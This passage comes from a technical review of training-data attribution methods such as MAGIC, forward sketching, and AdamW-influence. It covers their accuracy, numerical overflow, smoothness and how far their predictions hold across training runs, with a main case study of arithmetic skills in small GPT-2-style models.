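With 500 replays, one for each query, the scores were 0.91 and 0.995. SPELL beats the practical alternatives, but with a tenth of the replays it keeps well under half the accuracy. A better rule for choosing combinations would not help much, because even the ideal combinations reached only 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The influences on 500 different images are too varied for 50 combinations to represent.

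As intended, MAGE had a lower relative error than SPELL with 50 replays on CIFAR-10 (0.49 compared with 0.84), although MAGE's LDS was also lower. A user can tell in advance how unevenly the size of influences is spread across queries, because in both models, ranking queries by the size of their gradients at the end of training gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size of their influences.

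### Sketching a run before the query is known

MAGIC requires the measurement to be chosen before the walk starts, which is awkward for many questions people would like to ask. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of a model that generates something resembling an artist's work. To find out whether the artist's training images caused this output, one would ask how probable it would have been without them, but nobody could have asked this before the output appeared.

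Gunn's method prepares for later questions by differentiating forwards in random directions. A simplified version gives every training example a random sign, +1 or −1, and changes all the weights at once according to their signs. One forward pass computes the derivative of the final parameters in that direction, and the user stores it. When a query arrives, multiplying its gradient by the stored derivative gives the sum of all the influences, each with its sign. Multiplying this sum by the sign of example $i$ gives

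$$I_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_i\sigma_j I_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the sign of example $j$. The second term is noise with an average of zero, so averaging over many random sets of signs leaves the influence of example $i$. No part of the stored data depends on the query, and the forward pass doesn't need to revisit old states, so there is no need for REPLAY.

The full method uses random complex numbers instead of signs and also computes higher-order derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. These derivatives can reduce extrapolation error, which MAGIC cannot do. In the two-step run above, the straight-line prediction for the final $t$ without example A was 0.125. Adding the second-order term changes it to −0.0625, and adding the third-order term gives exactly 0, the true value. With higher-order terms, the predicted effect of removing a group can also differ from the sum of its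 members' effects. Gunn regards this as essential, because extra computation cannot reduce the error of a purely additive prediction for a group of closely related examples.

Gunn proves that the prediction error can be made as small as one likes for a fixed number of deletions. For an error of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the cost of training, the cost of each prediction and the storage all grow by a factor of roughly

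$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much computation and storage. An error of 0.01 would multiply both by at least 10,000, before counting the logarithm and the constants, and the method would need as much storage as at least 10,000 trained models. Unlike MAGIC, however, it requires preparation only once, regardless of the number of queries.

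The proof assumes that the run is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough for a few of them to suffice. Stability plays the same role here as smoothness does for MAGIC, but it restricts all the higher derivatives, not only how fast the first one changes. Gunn found that the assumption held in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. No one yet knows whether it holds for a network the size of ResNet-9, let alone Gemma-2B.

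## A language model trained from scratch: where the exact derivative stops predicting

MAGIC predicted the results of retraining well for fine-tuned language models, whose parameters change little during the steps it differentiates. Lee and colleagues tried the harder case of language models trained from random initial parameters, where the run is much longer and the model has to learn everything it can do.

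They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples that show every step, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short programs. Some training problems required multiplying first and then adding, but none required adding first and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of this missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

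An 86-million-parameter model solved 189 of the 200 problems after training on a billion tokens (small units of text). The main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200. Models trained without arithmetic solved none, so the skill depended on the arithmetic data. MAGIC scored each 512-token block of training text by its influence on the loss on held-out problems.

### Overflow

MAGIC carries a gradient backwards from the end of training to the start. In the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, the length of this gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor between

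$$1.004^{30518} \approx 10^{53} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.005^{30518} \approx 10^{66}.$$

The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A gradient that starts with length 1 passes this limit after about 22,000 steps at the lower rate and 18,000 at the higher one. In the actual run, 44.7% of the block scores were not finite, and the largest finite score was $5.5 \times 10^{30}$.

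A 64-bit format could store these values, since its limit is about $10^{308}$, but the scores would still be useless as predictions. A score of $10^{30}$ predicts that removing one block would change the loss by $10^{30}$, while the loss of a working language model rarely changes by more than a few units. Such a derivative can be correct and still give accurate predictions only for extremely small changes in the training weights.

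Suppose removing a block shifts the parameters by a millionth early in training, and the shift grows by 0.5% per step. After 1,000 steps it is only 147 millionths, but after 10,000 steps the straight-line prediction is more than $10^{15}$. The prediction would suffer from extrapolation error long before that, because the real parameters would have moved to a region where the slopes are different and the shift would no longer grow as predicted.

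### Clipping and damping

Lee and colleagues repeated an affected run and clipped the gradient during the backward pass through training, which keeps its size below a limit. The training itself was bit-for-bit identical. All the scores were now finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another.

Each of these correlations comes from 12 retrained subsets. With so few, unrelated rankings have correlations at least this far from zero about half the time or more, so the clipped scores did no better than chance. The test is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but it makes a correlation above 0.9, as in fine-tuning, very unlikely.

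Clipping also changes what the scores measure. Suppose the gradient grows tenfold with each step back, so that it should be 1, 10 and 100 at three successive steps. With a limit of 5, clipping makes it 1, 5 and 5. A block from the earliest of these steps should count 100 times as much as a similar block from the last, but it counts only five times as much. The clipped scores are not the derivative, so their failure doesn't prove that the true derivative would have failed too.

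The other remedy was to make training smoother by adding a larger constant under the square root in the optimiser. Lee and colleagues call this damping, but it is unrelated to the damping of a curvature matrix. With a constant of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model solved none of the 200 problems. A likely reason is that the constant shrinks the training steps. If a parameter's gradient is typically 0.0001, adding $10^{-4}$ under the root raises the divisor from 0.0001 to 0.01, making the step a hundred times smaller. No setting they tried let the model learn arithmetic while keeping the scores stable for the full run.

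### Short windows

Lee and colleagues then computed influences for a short stretch of training instead. They started from a saved checkpoint and trained for 100 more steps on new text. They repeated these steps 48 times for each of four such windows in the training of the 152-million-parameter model, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time. The table gives the LDS over eight held-out problems.

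| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range across the eight problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

The predictions were therefore accurate before, during and after the model learned the skill, though least accurate just as it began to solve the problems. A simpler method, taking the dot product of each block's gradient with the test gradient at the starting checkpoint, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on two of these windows. Following the training steps clearly helped, but the study has no comparison with stronger approximations. One such method, SOURCE, exceeded a 24-hour limit while still preparing its first segment.

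The LDS was much lower for longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks in each batch, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for one of 200 steps, and −0.08 for one of 400 steps. If the gradient grew as fast in these windows as in the full run, it would grow only five- to sevenfold over 400 steps. The straight-line prediction can therefore fail long before the numbers overflow.

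Batch size may matter as well as window length. The LDS fell to 0.08 with 64 blocks per batch, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 with 512. But a smaller batch also meant more steps for the same amount of data, and every window with 512 blocks per batch had only 25 steps. Batch size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because a 100-step window with 128 blocks per batch reached an LDS of 0.85, higher than a window of the same length with 256. Running the smaller model for 100 steps with 512 blocks per batch would have helped to separate the two factors, but Lee and colleagues did not do this.

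The study is a preprint about two small models and one artificial skill. Most of the windows used a single seed, and the four windows in the table all come from the same training run. The contrast between 0.99 and near zero is too large for noise to explain easily, but the window length at which predictions fail could be quite different in another model.

Computing influences within a window of training also holds the starting checkpoint fixed. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code then solved 130 of the 200 problems, compared with 26 for the one trained on web text. Influences computed within the arithmetic phase predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for both models, with an LDS above 0.99. But they could not show that code was better preparation than web text,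 because that earlier training was outside the window.

### Measuring smoothness

Engstrom and colleagues borrow their definition of smooth training from optimisation theory. A function $f$ is $\beta$-smooth at $w$ if, for every other $w'$,

$$\|\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(w')\| \le \beta\,\|w - w'\|.$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more slowly the gradient changes, and the further a straight line stays accurate. Nobody can check this for every $w'$, so they measure smoothness in one direction $v$, using three ordinary training runs at $w$, $w + hv$ and $w + 2hv$, where $h$ is a small number. If $f$ is a straight line along this direction, the output changes equally between the first and second runs and between the second and third. The measure is the difference between these two changes, divided by $h^2$:

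$$S = \frac{\big|f(w+2hv) - 2f(w+hv) + f(w)\big|}{h^2}.$$

The value of $S$ is hard to interpret and depends on which output one measures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use a second measure, computed from the trained parameters, that ranges from −1 to 1. Each parameter scores +1 if it moves in the same direction in both intervals and −1 if it reverses. The measure is the average of these scores, weighted by each parameter's net change from the first run to the third.

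For example, suppose one parameter ends at 0, 1 and 3 in the three runs, and another ends at 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The first gets +1 with a weight of 3, and the second gets −1 with a weight of 0.2. The smoothness is (3 − 0.2)/3.2, or 0.875. This is close to the maximum, even though the first parameter moved twice as far in the second interval as in the first. The measure reflects changes of direction but not speed, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a straight line predicts well.

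It was nevertheless a useful guide. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to different versions of a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with random noise added to the pixels of 1,000 training images as the direction $v$. Smoothness improved with wider layers, a smaller final output, and batch normalisation (which rescales values within a batch) placed before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it. When they used metagradients to raise the validation loss, it rose further in the smoother versions.

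For the experiment with altered training images, they also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, with average pooling. The smooth classifier was only slightly less accurate before the attack than a standard one (92.0% compared with 92.8%). In the arithmetic models, by contrast, stronger damping destroyed the skill the researchers wanted to explain.

In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The average benchmark score was 0.22 with the chosen data, 0.18 with the best previous method, and 0.13 without filtering. They computed the effect of giving examples extra weight at a single step, and picked step 2,800 of 3,125 because it made training look smoothest. The gradient therefore passed through only about the last tenth of the run.

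### Leaving an example out of one step

Deng and colleagues studied how prediction error builds up between the step where an example is used and the end of training. Their methods predict the effect of removing an example from a single step. Training runs normally until step $s$, the update at that step leaves out example $i$, and all later steps use the original batches. This removes the example entirely if the run passes through the data only once, but if there are several passes, the example still appears at its other steps.

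For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the predicted change in the test loss $\phi$ is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\phi(\theta_K)^{\top}\,(I - \eta_{K-1}H_{K-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s).$$

This formula, called SGD-influence, multiplies one term of the unrolled sum by the gradient of the test loss and flips the sign, because it predicts the effect of removing a training example. To save computation, Deng and colleagues replace each Hessian with the average outer product of each training gradient with itself.

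The formula gives the wrong answer when the optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. Suppose that at the first step of training, one parameter's gradient is 2, and one example contributes half of it. AdamW divides 2 by the square root of 4 and takes a step of size $\eta$. Without the example, it divides 1 by the square root of 1 and takes the same step. SGD-influence predicts that the step would shrink from $2\eta$ to $\eta$.

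AdamW-influence, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, therefore tracks the predicted changes in both averages as well as in the parameters. Leaving out weight decay, AdamW updates each parameter by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\hat m_k$ is the average gradient, $\hat v_k$ is the average squared gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Both averages include a correction for having started at zero. Let $r_k$ be the predicted change in the parameters at step $k$. Differentiating the update gives

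$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \eta\left(\frac{\delta\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\varepsilon} - \frac{\hat m_k\,\delta\hat v_k}{2\sqrt{\hat v_k}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\varepsilon)^2}\right),$$

where $\delta\hat m_k$ and $\delta\hat v_k$ are the predicted changes in the two averages. At step $s$, these changes come from subtracting the example's gradient. At later steps, the change in the batch gradient is $H_k r_k$, which feeds into both averages. In the one-parameter example, the two terms in the brackets cancel if $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so the method correctly predicts no change.

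### Learning rate and remaining steps

Deng and colleagues tested both formulas on a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST in a single pass of 78 steps. They removed each of 200 random examples in turn from its training step, finished the training, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predictions. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Learning rate | Trained with AdamW: AdamW-influence | Trained with AdamW: SGD-influence | Trained with SGD: AdamW-influence | Trained with SGD: SGD-influence |
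|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The formula that matches the optimiser was better in every row. For GPT-2 fine-tuned with AdamW, it roughly doubled the correlation, for instance from 0.37 to 0.73. But even the matching formula predicted poorly at high learning rates. On the MNIST network trained with AdamW, its correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to 0.21 at $10^{-3}$.

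The error also grew with the number of steps left after the removal. For examples used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested here, $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. The GPT-2 results suggest that a longer run increases the error more when the learning rate is higher. Doubling the number of training texts, which doubled the steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at $10^{-5}$.

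However, a lower learning rate also slows learning. AdamW usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so in 78 steps at $10^{-5}$ each parameter of the MNIST network could move by only about 0.0008, and predictions are easy for a network that has hardly changed. To learn as much at this rate as at $10^{-3}$, the network would need many more steps, and the error would have longer to build up.

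Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. Their experiments cannot fully separate this error from the error in the curvature, because both formulas use the substitute for the Hessian. Under SGD with small steps, this substitute, like the one in SOURCE, cannot reproduce an effect that grows during training. At a low learning rate, the curvature has little effect on the result, so both errors shrink together. MAGIC could be used to separate them because it uses the exact curvature.

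They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. At each step, the error added to one parameter is roughly proportional to

$$\eta\left(\frac{\|r_k\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}} + \frac{(H_k r_k)^2}{\hat v_k}\right).$$

Across 4,992 training examples, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the parameters. Both terms contain the square of the predicted change, so doubling the predicted change quadruples the new error. This may be one reason the longer windows failed. At a growth of 0.5% per step, the predicted change doubles about every 139 steps, and the error grows faster than the prediction.

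### How far ahead to look

One response is to predict only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues did this to select data during training. At each step, they scored a batch of candidate examples by their predicted effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later and trained on the best ones. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. In all four of their settings, including two with a language model of about a billion parameters, looking a few steps ahead was at least as good as scoring the examples over a completed run.

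A horizon of one or a few training steps can also be too short. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used metagradients to learn how to weight the training data for a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. They divided training into at most 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time, updating the data weights after each. Segments of only a few steps gave significantly worse results. With longer segments, the test loss on science and coding questions was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection that used TRAK scores.

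The two studies use the derivative in different ways, so their best lengths are not directly comparable. Driss and colleagues also update the weights repeatedly, so each derivative only has to give a good direction for a small change, which is easier than predicting what happens when an example is removed completely.

### What carries over to another run

Even an accurate ranking of training blocks for one model may be of little use for the next. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings from different runs, and the most extreme 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

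The results by data format were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, and about the same multiple of the most harmful 5%. This pattern recurred across seeds and settings. It shows that the model was sensitive to these formats, but not whether they helped, because each format's average score was small and changed sign between windows.

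Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time from the training data and trained the model for eight passes through the rest, with three seeds for each deletion. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems. It solved 126 without the isolated facts, 139 without the programs and 144 without the descriptions in words, compared with 148 when they deleted random blocks instead. Ranking the formats by how much their deletion hurt gives the same order as ranking them by how often they appeared among the most helpful blocks, although two rankings of four formats would agree by chance one time in 24.

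The total score of the worked examples did not reliably predict this collapse, perhaps because the examples can substitute for one another. The examples also share the test's format, so part of what the model lost may have been familiarity with that format rather than skill at arithmetic.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the arithmetic study, conclude that developers should use attribution to find properties of useful data and then test those properties in new runs. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Suppressing short toxic passages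 during training reduced it four- to tenfold, and suppressing passages chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters. All of these models were trained on the same collection of text, so it is still unknown whether the findings would help to filter a new one.
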